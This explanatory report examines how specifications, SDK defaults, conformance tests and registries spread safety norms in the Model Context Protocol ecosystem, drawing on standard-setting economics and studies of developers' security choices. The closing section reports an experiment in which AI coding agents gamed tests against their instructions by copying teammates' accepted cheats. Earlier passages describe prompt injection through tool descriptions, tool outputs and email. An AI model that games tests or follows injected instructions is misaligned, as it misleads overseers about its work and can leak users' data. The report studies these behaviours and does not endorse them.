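# Reference implementations, written specifications and the safety norms of agent ecosystems

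## What specifications, reference implementations and conformance tests do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Agents reach that software through shared protocols, which are agreed message formats that let one company's program use another company's tool without custom code for every pair. Developers who build on a protocol also have to settle safety questions, such as whether a person should approve a payment before the agent makes it, or whether a tool should answer requests from any machine on the network. They may find an answer in the protocol's written rules, in code they copied, in a test their software failed, or in a letter from a company that refused to list their product.

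The most widely used of these protocols is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI applications use external tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on the protocol's second anniversary, put total downloads of its official libraries above 5 billion, with more than 4.5 billion in the preceding year. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* had counted 97 million downloads a month of the Python and TypeScript libraries at the handover. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company's figure was over 700 million a month by late November 2026. Because automated build systems download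 the same library repeatedly, these totals are better evidence that a great deal of software depends on a few libraries than of how many people use MCP or how many servers there are.

### Text, code and tests

A specification is a document stating what any conforming implementation must, should or may do. MCP's is a set of web pages in English, and the current revision is dated 28 July 2026. It states most of its requirements using three capitalised words, MUST, SHOULD and MAY, known as normative keywords. These come from RFC 2119, a 1997 memo of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses all three.

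MUST marks a requirement. A server can label its tools, for instance as read-only, and the program that connects to it MUST treat those labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because a malicious server could label a file-deleting tool as harmless. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which an implementer may set aside for a good reason. For example, there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call. MAY marks an option. A server MAY show different tools to different callers, so that each sees only the tools it has permission to use.

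A rule can be mandatory without being precise. Servers MUST "implement proper access controls" and MUST limit the rate of tool calls, but the page doesn't define "proper" or specify a rate. A narrower rule on the same page is more precise. A server can ask for one of a tool's inputs to travel in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a web request, and it picks the header's name. If that name contains a line break, which an attacker could use to inject extra headers, a client connecting over HTTP MUST drop the tool. Two programmers working separately would write almost the same check for the line break, but they might implement "proper access controls" in completely different ways.

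A reference implementation is working code that a protocol's developers publish to show others how to implement the specification. An official SDK (software development kit) is a library that the protocol project maintains and on which most developers build their clients and servers. The same code can be both, but mistakes spread differently depending on how developers use it. If they copy an example, each copy must be fixed separately, whereas a new release of a library can fix every program whose owner upgrades. The maintainers of MCP's Ruby library made similar use of new releases in 2026. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), several releases, from version 1.2.0 on, reject input that earlier ones accepted.

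Libraries also come with defaults, the settings software uses when nobody changes them. For example, a default can determine whether a new server accepts connections only from its own computer or from the whole network. Many developers never make that choice, so the library's maintainers make it for them.

A conformance suite is a set of executable tests that checks whether an implementation does what the specification requires. A conformance gap is a requirement that the specification states but an implementation does not enforce. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a rule change the project has adopted, explains why reference code cannot replace these tests. Reference code proves that the feature can be built under one valid interpretation of the specification, but a TypeScript version does little to help the maintainer of a Rust library judge whether the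 Rust code is right. A test either gives a definite answer or starts an argument that exposes an ambiguity in the specification. Breaking a MUST requirement fails the test, breaking a SHOULD produces a warning, and a MAY needs no test.

The project grades its libraries by their conformance test results. Under Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 library must pass every required test and a Tier 2 library must pass 80 per cent, not counting tests that are disputed or cover experimental features. A library's server and client scores can differ widely. In August 2026 the official PHP library passed all 67 server tests but 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*.

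### One tool call from start to finish

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a chat app or a coding assistant. It holds the conversation, runs the language model and contains the clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same computer or over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and for keeping servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into one another.

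Suppose a user asks a chat app connected to a weather server about the weather in New York. The client first sends a `tools/list` request to find out what the server offers. The reply gives each tool a name, such as `get_weather`, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a formal account of the inputs. `get_weather` requires one input, the location, as text. The reply in the specification's example has a lifetime of 300,000 milliseconds, so the client can reuse the list for five minutes. The host then gives the descriptions to the model. This already creates a risk, because the server's author wrote the descriptions and could hide a prompt injection in them. Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction.

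After the model chooses `get_weather` and fills in "New York", the host can check the call against a policy, show the user the tool and its input, and wait for approval before sending anything. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, calls the host the policy enforcement point and says that, on current research, human approval is the primary and often the only defence against an agent's harmful actions.

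Next the client sends a single web request. Its headers give the protocol version, the method (`tools/call`) and the tool's name. The body repeats the method and the name, and adds the location and some metadata about the client. The repetition lets a company's gateway, a checkpoint that all traffic passes through, allow or block particular tools without opening the body. But if nothing checked that the two matched, an attacker could put a harmless name in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The Model Context Protocol's release-candidate post (2026) explains that servers therefore reject any request in which they differ.

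The server checks the input and the caller's permissions and looks up the weather. Some tools need an answer from the user first, and the example in the same post is "Delete 3 files?". In that case the server returns an `input_required` result, the host asks the user, and the client resends the original call with the answer. A server may ask such questions only while it is handling a request. Earlier versions only recommended this restriction.

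The result comes back as 72°F and partly cloudy. The client passes it to the host, which gives it to the model, and the model writes a reply. Tool output is another place where an attacker can hide instructions, and the specification recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them.

Until July 2026, an MCP connection over the web began with a handshake, after which the server could issue a session number that tied the client to one machine. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both, which most writing about MCP predates. The protocol is now stateless, so each request carries everything the server needs to handle it, and any copy of the server can answer. A server can no longer rely on an earlier check of the caller. If a shopping server hands out a basket number, for example, it ought to check on every later call that the caller may use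 that basket. The *Tools* page gives this advice, but in a passage that is marked as non-normative and contains no requirement keyword, so a conformance test has nothing to check.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google gave to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, lets one AI agent delegate tasks to another. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) repeats Google's repair-shop analogy, in which MCP corresponds to a mechanic using the diagnostic equipment and A2A to a customer talking to the shop manager.

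### Where a safety rule can sit

Take one rule, that no tool deletes files until a person has agreed, and follow it through the system.

The safety norm can be written into the specification, which already includes a general version of it in the SHOULD about a human in the loop. Everyone who reads the specification will see it there, including people who write their own implementation from scratch, but they can ignore it without penalty.

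Maintainers could build an approval step into the SDK by making the library block calls until the application supplies an approval function. Skipping approval would then take some effort, but the library cannot check whether the function shows a real dialog or just returns "yes" every time.

Users see the rule only through the host's consent screen. A company that builds one applies it to all its users and every server they connect to, but a rival decides what its own users see.

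The last place is a registry, a catalogue from which developers or agents obtain packages, tool servers or skills. Its operators act before any tool is called, for example by rejecting a server whose deletion tools carry no warning label. Claude's connectors directory, to which developers submit their servers, listed over 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). However, a directory's reviewers are not present when a tool runs, and they cannot control servers that users get elsewhere.

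### Four kinds of safety norm

A safety norm is a protective practice that most implementers in an ecosystem follow and expect others to follow, whether or not a written rule requires it. Norms differ in who can check that they are followed, and this probably affects whether a specification, a reference implementation or a conformance test suits them best.

Some safety norms are rules about the messages programs exchange, such as the rule that a message's header must match its body. MCP's conformance rules count a behaviour as observable if the program at the other end can detect it from the messages, or from side effects such as status codes and exit codes. Someone without the source code can therefore test for observable behaviour.

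Other norms are defaults, whose strength depends on how many people leave them unchanged. An outsider can sometimes see the result of a default, such as a server that accepts requests from anywhere on the internet, but cannot tell whether the operator chose that setting or never considered it.

Consent and logging happen inside the application. The specification recommends that clients ask before sensitive operations and log tool use for audit, but a server receives the same bytes whether or not anyone read the prompt carefully. The conformance rules therefore don't require tests for what a client displays or how it works internally. Even a MUST can be exempt, such as the requirement that clients distrust a server's labels, because a client's messages don't show whether it does. Checking these requirements means inspecting the application itself.

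Some duties arise only when someone combines several systems. MCP asks for tool names to be unique within a single server, so two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and a client connected to both needs a way to tell them apart. The specification recommends adding a prefix, but warns against using the server's declared name for it, since two servers may declare the same one. Neither server's developer has done anything wrong, and testing either server alone would not reveal the problem. A more serious problem can arise when one server reads private mail and another posts to public websites. An instruction hidden in an email could get the agent to carry data from the first to the second, even though both servers conform to the specification.

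A single norm can belong to two of these kinds. When a client logs in through OAuth, the usual web procedure for giving an application limited access, it receives a code and a field called `iss`, which names the service that issued the code. Clients must now check that field, if it is present, before they use the code. The check involves a message and is easy to test. But the attack it blocks, in which one service tricks the client into handing over another service's code, works only against a client that deals with several services, which is why the maintainers regard it as more common in MCP.

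### Four candidate answers

One view is that library code shapes what developers build more than the written specification does. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (2026) comes close to this view when it says that "our SDKs are how developers experience MCP" and that many people now build clients and servers by pointing an AI agent at the libraries. A developer who never reads the specification still inherits the library's behavior. But the library doesn't determine what the application itself handles, including consent screens.

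Another possibility is that the written specification comes first. Under MCP's rules, if a test contradicts the specification, the test is wrong. The November 2026 posts of the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggest that the maintainers will publish each specification on its planned date even if a library is late. The same posts describe a draft for file transfers in which the host gets the user's approval before sending a file, and nobody has yet published a reference implementation of it. Publishing a specification first doesn't ensure that libraries will follow it. The case for conformance tests began with the complaint that library maintainers may depart from the specification each time they translate its English into code, and that two supposedly compliant libraries sometimes disagree.

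That complaint also supports a third answer, that tests connect the written specification to the code. Carleton (2026), in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, argues that small differences in behaviour between libraries threaten the protocol's basic promise, compatibility without coordination. Since the July 2026 revision, a proposal that changes observable behaviour cannot become final without a test. The rule covers only observable behaviour, which excludes most of consent and logging.

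Finally, gatekeepers such as registries and dominant hosts may decide which safety norms take hold. Gaire and colleagues point to browser extensions and to the package registries npm and PyPI, which began open and tightened their rules after abuse forced the operators to act. On this view, specifications, code and tests have little effect until somebody with the power to exclude adopts them. But a gatekeeper's rules apply only on its own platform, and two large hosts may want different rules.

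Nothing forces the same answer on every norm. Tests might settle message formats while hosts settle consent.

### Four yardsticks

A norm can "succeed" in several senses that recur in the evidence. Adoption is how many implementers follow the norm. Soundness is how well the norm protects people when implementers follow it. Uniformity is how similar practice becomes, which is useful in itself because users learn what to expect and gateways can rely on the headers. A norm can do well in one sense and badly in another. A careless default in a popular library would be widely adopted and make practice uniform, but it would protect people poorly. A good recommendation, marked SHOULD in a specification that nobody reads, would be sound but would produce little adoption or uniformity.

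The last criterion is correctability, or how easily people can fix a norm that turns out to be wrong. The schedule for fixes depends on the carrier. MCP's maintainers plan to revise the specification every six months, and a feature stays in it for at least twelve months after they deprecate it. The maintainers of a Tier 1 library have to fix a critical bug within seven days, though the fix reaches only the programs whose owners upgrade. Example code that somebody has already pasted into a product has no schedule for fixes.

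## What theories of standard-setting predict

Economists studied the choice between agreeing on a rule and shipping a product long before anyone built an AI agent. In their basic case, two firms would both gain from using the same design but disagree about which one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives each firm a payoff of B if each uses the design it prefers. If they match, each gets at least C, which is larger than B, and the firm whose design wins gets an extra D, perhaps because it has a head start or owns a patent. Matching on either design is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm could do better by switching alone. Almost any way of choosing the design works when D is close to zero, but each firm pushes harder for its own design as D grows.

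### Committees, markets and a mixture

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways for two firms to settle on a common standard. In the committee, the firms negotiate before either makes an irreversible choice. This is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out for its own design until one gives in. In the market, the firms don't negotiate, but either can commit irrevocably to its own design, and if only one does, the other follows. Game theorists call this grab-the-dollar, because a player who grabs alone gets the dollar, but if both grab at once, both lose.

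The committee coordinates more often because a failed meeting leads to another meeting, whereas two simultaneous launches cannot be undone. It is also slower, because a firm can hold out for another meeting in the hope that its rival will give in. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee does better than the market even after they accounted for the value of speed.

Their third arrangement is a hybrid, in which the firms negotiate but either may also go ahead alone. In their model, the hybrid outperforms the committee. Farrell and Simcoe explain that the market adds speed while the committee makes a split less likely, and they see a similar logic in the "running code" half of the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) motto. However, Van Wegberg (2003) points out in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* that firms may adopt incompatible technologies while the committee is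 still negotiating.

For agent protocols, a written specification is roughly equivalent to a standard set by a committee, and a library that everyone builds on before the specification settles is roughly equivalent to the first mover in a market.

### Two firms and two authorisation designs

This example uses invented numbers and a simplified version of the three games' rules. Firm 1 wants every tool server to check the user's permissions on each call. Firm 2 wants a central gateway to check them and issue a short-lived pass. A firm gets 10 if both use its design, 6 if both use the other's, and 2 if they use different designs, so B is 2, C is 6 and D is 4. Each month of delay takes a tenth off what each firm eventually gets.

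In the market, each firm ships its design in a given month with probability p. Shipping is worth 2p + 10(1 − p), since the firm gets 2 if its rival ships too and 10 otherwise. Waiting is worth 6p + 0.9(1 − p)V, where V is the value of facing the same choice next month. A firm randomises only if both options are worth the same, and setting both equal to V gives p = 5/9. At least one firm usually ships in the first month, but in 5 of every 13 cases both ship at once and the split is permanent.

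In the committee, each firm gives in at a monthly meeting with probability q, and if both give in, a coin toss decides. Giving in is worth 8q + 6(1 − q), and holding out is worth 10q + 0.9(1 − q)V. The two are equal when q is about 0.145, so most meetings end without agreement, but with no deadline the firms always agree eventually. In the hybrid, the firms meet first each month, and either may ship if they don't agree.

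| Game | Average months to a result | Chance of a permanent split | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.2 | 38% | 5.6 |
| Committee | 3.7 | 0% | 6.3 |
| Hybrid | 1.2 | 28% | 6.2 |

The committee does better than the market here, as it does in Farrell and Saloner's model, but the hybrid does slightly worse than the committee. That second result is fragile, because the hybrid does slightly better (5.98 against 5.91) if the firms hold another round when both give in, instead of tossing a coin. The link between conflict and delay is much stronger. Cutting D from 4 to 1 reduces the committee's average delay from 3.7 months to 1.4.

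### Delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force

Simcoe looked for that link in real committees in *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012). The IETF, which writes many of the internet's standards, was made up mostly of academic and government members when it began in 1986. As the internet became commercial, companies with products to protect joined. Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that 249 IETF working groups considered, all submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each draft, Simcoe measured the number of days from first submission to final revision.

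Simcoe measured how much money was at stake by the share of email domains on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might also have harder technical problems than academic ones, which would skew a direct comparison, so Simcoe used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control group. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so firms have little reason to fight over them.

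Standards took 774 days on average and the other documents took 595. Each extra percentage point of commercial share added 7.8 days to a standard's time relative to the control group, or 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group. The commercial share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation. Delays grew most in the applications and transport areas, where companies were inventing new products, and least in long-settled areas such as routing.

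The main weakness is that authors could move a controversial draft off the standards track, which would hide some of the conflict. Correcting for this raised Simcoe's estimate to 12.3 days per point, but with a much wider margin of error. The result fits the war of attrition model well. It doesn't show that the delay was wasteful, because proposals can improve while people argue, and Simcoe did not measure what users gained or lost.

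If an argument lasted as long as the average IETF standard took to complete, MCP would go through four of its planned six-monthly revisions before the argument ended. A library maintainer who has to release something in the meantime will pick an answer, and that answer may well become the norm.

### Why open code helps a protocol spread

Agreeing on a standard does not ensure that people will use it. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thaler and Aboba (2008) used case studies to examine adoption. They count a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and as "wildly successful" if it far exceeds its intended scale or purpose, as HTTP did.

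Thaler and Aboba's first condition for a protocol's success is that the benefits outweigh the costs for each organisation that has to change something. It also helps if early adopters gain before everybody else joins. The next factor is freely available code, which they write often matters more than any technical consideration. For example, Novell's IPX was in many ways technically superior to IPv4, the internet's addressing protocol, but arguably lost because IPv4 had open code. Their list also includes an open specification and good technical design.

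Thaler and Aboba list protection against attack only among the factors for wild success. A protocol can therefore get established with weak security and become a target once it is popular, which they call "death by success". They drew these lessons from a handful of cases they chose, and they note that failed designs sometimes had the same advantages. Still, the ordering supports the view that code spreads a protocol without any assurance that the code is safe.

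### Why a missing check is harder to notice than a missing field

Compatibility rules are largely self-enforcing because a firm that breaks them immediately loses the benefit of compatibility. For example, if a developer forgets to send the header that names the tool in an MCP call, the server rejects the request, the demonstration fails, and the developer fixes the mistake that afternoon.

Now suppose the developer sends every field correctly but saves some work by never checking `iss`, the field that names the login service. Every login through an honest service still works, so nobody learns of the omission until an attacker exploits it or a tester sends a forged response.

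Much of the eventual damage also falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $500 to write and removes a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected benefit is $2,000, so the check is worth writing. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, the check is worth only $200 to the developer, who rationally skips it.

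This fails Thaler and Aboba's first condition, that every organisation asked to change should gain by it. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) lists several remedies, including free source code, which lowers the cost, and regulation, which makes refusal expensive. If an official library cuts the cost of the check from $500 to $50, the developer gains by using it, even though the developer's share of the loss hasn't changed. A registry that refuses unsafe servers instead increases what the developer loses by skipping the check. A MUST in the specification changes neither the cost of the check nor the loss from skipping it, unless someone tests for compliance or the developer feels bound by it.

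### A changed default against a stronger word

If 1,000 servers were running and none verified its callers, the protocol's maintainers could turn verification on by default in the SDK, or they could change a SHOULD in the specification to a MUST. The percentages below are assumptions chosen to show how the effects of these two changes might be compared, not survey estimates.

If 80 per cent of the 1,000 servers use the official SDK, half of their owners upgrade within a year, and 90 per cent of those leave the new setting on, the default would protect 360 servers (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9). If 30 per cent of owners notice the change in wording, half of those act on it, and 80 per cent of their attempts work, the new wording would protect 120 (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8).

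| Assumption changed | Protected by the new default | Protected by the MUST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 120 |
| Only 10% of SDK users upgrade | 72 | 120 |
| Only 45% keep the new setting | 180 | 120 |
| All the servers are new and start on the latest SDK | 720 | 120 |
| 90% of owners notice the MUST | 360 | 360 |

The upgrade rate matters most. If owners upgrade fewer than about one in six servers, the stronger wording in the specification has more effect than the new default. This could easily happen if the new default breaks working software and owners put off upgrading. For servers that developers have yet to build, the default has a large advantage. The wording could become as effective if something brought it to nearly every owner's attention, such as a registry that sends warnings or a coding agent that reads the current specification each time.

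The two routes also interact. A MUST that comes with a conformance test can oblige the SDK's maintainers to change the default, since a Tier 1 library has to pass every required test. If the MUST also reached 12 per cent of the 640 servers that the default missed, the two together would reach about 437 servers. That figure is probably too high, because owners who never upgrade are unlikely to read specification changes.

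Counting protected servers also ignores how the protection can fail. The 360 servers share one piece of code, so a single bug in it could expose all of them. Of the 150 attempts to implement the MUST, 30 fail, each perhaps in a different way.

### Where the models fit agent protocols badly

In the two-firm game, each firm must adopt one of two designs in full. The game doesn't allow for developers who adopt a protocol's message format but leave out its safety checks. Farrell and Simcoe do discuss partial standards, in which a committee agrees on what it can and leaves the rest to each vendor, and converters that join incompatible systems. Simcoe (2013) found that the internet's standards are modular, with different groups specialising in different parts. MCP's requirement for "proper access controls" looks like a partial standard. It is easy to agree to because it leaves the hard part open,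 so in the game's terms the firms have matched without settling what they would have fought over.

The basic games also assume that each firm knows what each outcome is worth. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) instead assumed that each side knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Delay then helps to select the better proposal, because a firm with a better proposal will hold out longer. Sometimes this beats an immediate random choice, and sometimes the better standard isn't worth the wait. A neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better. This supports giving maintainers the power to decide. But the model still assumes that somebody knows how good the proposals are, and with a new defence against prompt injection, perhaps nobody does until attackers have tried it. If so, a firm's willingness to hold out reflects its confidence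 or its money more than the quality of its proposal.

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. The payoffs in the authorisation example cover only the two firms. Suppose users would also lose 5 through data theft under the gateway design and nothing under the per-call design. The firms' payoffs would be the same, so they would play as before, and whenever they agreed they would be as likely to choose the gateway as the safer design. A committee would settle on the gateway more often than a market would, because it almost never splits and so more reliably agrees on one design or the other. A powerful customer or a government could change the firms' payoffs or impose the safer design, though Farrell and Simcoe warn that officials may lack the expertise to choose, or may lock everyone into the wrong standard.

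## Experiments on whether programmers and AI agents follow rules or examples

The comparison between a new default and stronger wording relied on guesses about how many developers notice a rule, try to follow it and implement it correctly. Researchers have measured some of these rates by giving programmers the same task with different documentation, libraries or instructions. Most of the experiments concern phone apps and passwords, but people building tool servers also have to choose between a secure version and an insecure one that usually works just as well in a demonstration.

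### Explanations against code that people can paste

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *You Get Where You're Looking for*, tested whether where developers look for help affects the security of their code. They recruited 54 people with Android experience, most of them students, and gave each person four programming tasks, allowing 20 to 30 minutes per task. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only two books, and another only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A fourth group could use the whole web and the books.

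Every task had secure and insecure solutions, and the instructions didn't ask for security. The researchers checked beforehand that each source contained a secure solution. In one task, participants had to set up an encrypted connection to a website whose certificate, the document that proves a site's identity, named the wrong address. A secure solution made an exception for that one mismatch, while an insecure one accepted any certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. In the other tasks, participants stored a login and password on the phone, opened a service only to the same developer's other apps, and added a button that dials customer support without asking for an unnecessary permission.

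Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) give the results in a later article. The two right-hand columns here come from multiplying their percentages.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure, among those that worked | Working and secure, among all attempts | Working but insecure, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51% | 34% | 33% |
| Books | 66% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
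| Official documentation | 40% | 86% | 34% | 6% |

Stack Overflow and the official documentation led to about the same share of working, secure solutions. But people using Stack Overflow also produced many programs that worked but were insecure, while people using the documentation more often failed to produce a working program. The 86 per cent figure rests on only 21 working solutions, and it may overstate the documentation's benefit if the people who produced them were the better programmers.

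Outside a laboratory, a developer whose code doesn't run keeps looking for a solution, as the free-choice group did. All of them opened the official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow, where they often copied a snippet as the time limit approached. Of their working solutions, 66 per cent were secure, which was not significantly different from the Stack Overflow group's share.

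The participants' comments help explain the pattern. People with the documentation or the books could often describe the secure approach correctly but couldn't turn it into code, while people with Stack Overflow had code but often no explanation of it. Of the 41 relevant discussions the Stack Overflow group opened, 20 contained code ready to paste, and in 10 of those all the code was insecure. Only three of those 10 discussions mentioned the danger. Even a participant who knew the danger used a snippet anyway, saying "I know this is a very bad idea". Acar and colleagues recommended adding more secure, working examples to the official documentation, based on the problems developers ask about.

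The results suggest that a developer who understands a safety requirement may still fail to implement it in the time available, and will then take working code from wherever they can find it. However, Android's documentation isn't a specification, and no participant in this experiment had to interpret a requirement marked "MUST".

### Libraries that make the choice for the programmer

In 2017, Acar, Backes and colleagues compared five Python encryption libraries in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*. They emailed people who had contributed to Python projects on GitHub, assigned each volunteer one of the libraries, and analysed the work of 256 who finished. The participants read that they were writing an app for people whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, so they knew that security mattered.

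Some of the libraries made most of the technical choices automatically. Keyczar, for example, sets the encryption method and key size, whereas PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, leaves both to the programmer. With Keyczar, 18 of the 23 working solutions were secure, and the odds of a secure solution were about 25 times those with PyCrypto, although the margin of error ran from 6 to 95. However, few people got Keyczar working, and many gave up, partly because its documentation was poor.

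Good documentation with code examples helped people get even complicated libraries working, but it didn't make their code more secure. Participants who pasted code into a task had about three times the odds of a working solution, but pasting didn't help predict whether the solution was secure.

The content of the examples mattered more. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog or forum posts that turned out to contain insecure code. M2Crypto also leaves the choice of cipher to the programmer, but the top search results for it used AES, a modern cipher, and nobody using it chose an insecure one. The two libraries differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, but they seem to be the best explanation.

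People can misuse a secure example if they don't know which parts of it matter. When a program turns a password into an encryption key, it should mix in a random value called a salt, so that an attacker can't work out the keys for common passwords in advance. The documentation for the cryptography.io library showed a random salt but didn't explain why it had to be random, and participants who used that library wrote a fixed value into their code more often than the other participants did. A sentence of explanation might have prevented this mistake, though the study didn't test that.

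The library's simple interface also covered only some tasks. Its users did well on those and badly on tasks that required its lower-level functions. Across all five libraries, nobody wrote a secure certificate check. For 78 of 396 solutions in total, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure, and so would have had no reason to look for a rule.

Acar and colleagues also describe a study by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt that is closer to the choice between a specification and code. The study compared web applications that programmers had built to the same specification using different frameworks, which are ready-made structures for building applications. Security improved when a framework applied a protection automatically, but programmers readily forgot protections they had to apply themselves. This supports building protections into a library's default behaviour, and suggests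 that merely making them available achieves much less.

### Telling programmers to store passwords securely

A website shouldn't store passwords in plaintext, meaning as users typed them. It should add a salt to each password and hash the result, which produces a string that is hard to turn back into the password. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, studied whether programmers do this without being told. They gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration system of a social network. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy the programming tools were to use. Every student in the second group stored the passwords in plaintext.

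The researchers then extended the experiment to 40 students. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reports that 14 of the 20 students who received the instruction tried to store passwords securely, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Half of the students used Spring, a framework with optional secure password storage. From the first 20 students' results, the researchers concluded that such optional support isn't enough, because developers also need to be told when and how to use it.

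Students may cut corners in an exercise, and several said they would have stored the passwords securely in a product for a real company. Naiakshina and others therefore hired freelance developers for a follow-up, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, and again found that significantly fewer people stored passwords securely when they weren't instructed to. Some freelancers used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and thought it protected the passwords.

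Asking programmers to write a specification first has a much weaker effect than asking them for security. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues, 2021) asked 138 programmers to write code that stores a password, and asked 61 of them to write a specification first. The researchers scored the code out of 7, with 6 representing good industrial practice. The programmers asked for a specification averaged 1.03 and the others averaged 0.47. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages are very poor, and only two of the 138 programmers reached 6. The programmers wrote the specifications themselves, so the specifications could contain only what they already knew.

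The instruction in the student experiments probably worked by directing the students' attention. It was one sentence about one requirement, and it came with the task. Developers may not see a MUST on a long specification page while they are writing the relevant code, and if they don't, they are in much the same position as the students who weren't given the instruction.

### Programmers with AI assistants

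Explicit rules might matter less if the AI agents that many people now use to build servers supplied the protections that programmers forget. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* by repeating the password experiments with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They divided the freelancers into four groups of 20. One group received no extra instruction, one had to use an AI tool, one had to store the passwords securely, and one received both instructions. Everyone was allowed to use AI, even if they weren't told to.

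When freelancers submitted passwords in plaintext, the researchers sent the work back and asked them to store the passwords securely. The scores are averages on the same seven-point scale.

| Instruction | First submission | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Telling people to store passwords securely made their first submissions more secure, whether or not they were also told to use AI. The instruction to use AI didn't improve security. Among people who received both instructions, those who used AI scored much higher than those who didn't. But participants chose whether to use it, and those who ignored the AI instruction may also have been more likely to ignore the security instruction.

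Sending the work back resembles a conformance test, because the researchers looked for one specific fault and returned any program that had it. The final score of the group without instructions rose to 5.2 from 1.3, above the first-attempt scores of people who had known the rule from the start. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people who had used a weak hash function didn't get a second chance. Still, 35 of the 41 people whose work came back submitted a new version, which suggests that most developers act on a specific failure report.

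The student recordings show why an assistant's sound advice may not end up in the program. ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt, a suitable hash function, to one student, who adopted every suggestion in the answer except that one. It also recommended bcrypt to two students who had asked about secure storage, but they didn't want to add an outside library or couldn't get it to work. When they asked for an alternative, ChatGPT gave them code that used SHA-256, which is much easier to attack when used this way. If the project had already included a suitable function, as an official SDK could, they would have had no reason to switch.

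These experiments tested people working with assistants that are now two or three years old. Current coding agents write and run whole programs with much less involvement from the programmer, so the scores may be out of date. The effect of asking for security may have changed less, but testing that would require giving current agents the same task with and without a security instruction.

### AI agents that see a teammate cheat

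In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined what AI agents do when a written rule conflicts with another agent's example. The study covers cheating within programming tasks, not how protocols are designed or how developers adopt them. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and recorded the designs and predictions beforehand. About four-fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

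Each agent received a programming problem with a test in which one of the expected answers was wrong, so a correct program would fail. An agent could cheat by making its program return that wrong answer. The instructions always prohibited agents from tampering with the tests or writing code to handle particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automatic tests had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents whose record contained a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

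The cheats in those teams arose naturally, so the agents that saw one might have differed in other ways, such as having a problem that was easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also controlled what the record contained. Adding one accepted cheat increased cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for an older model, gpt-4.1. The 44 per cent probably reflects the influence of a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment without any example, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they saw that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they didn't.

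Agents copied code more often when it was marked as accepted, but some copied it even when it wasn't. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents seem to have treated the accepted label as permission, while the code gave them a method that worked regardless of the label. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would have stopped the copying.

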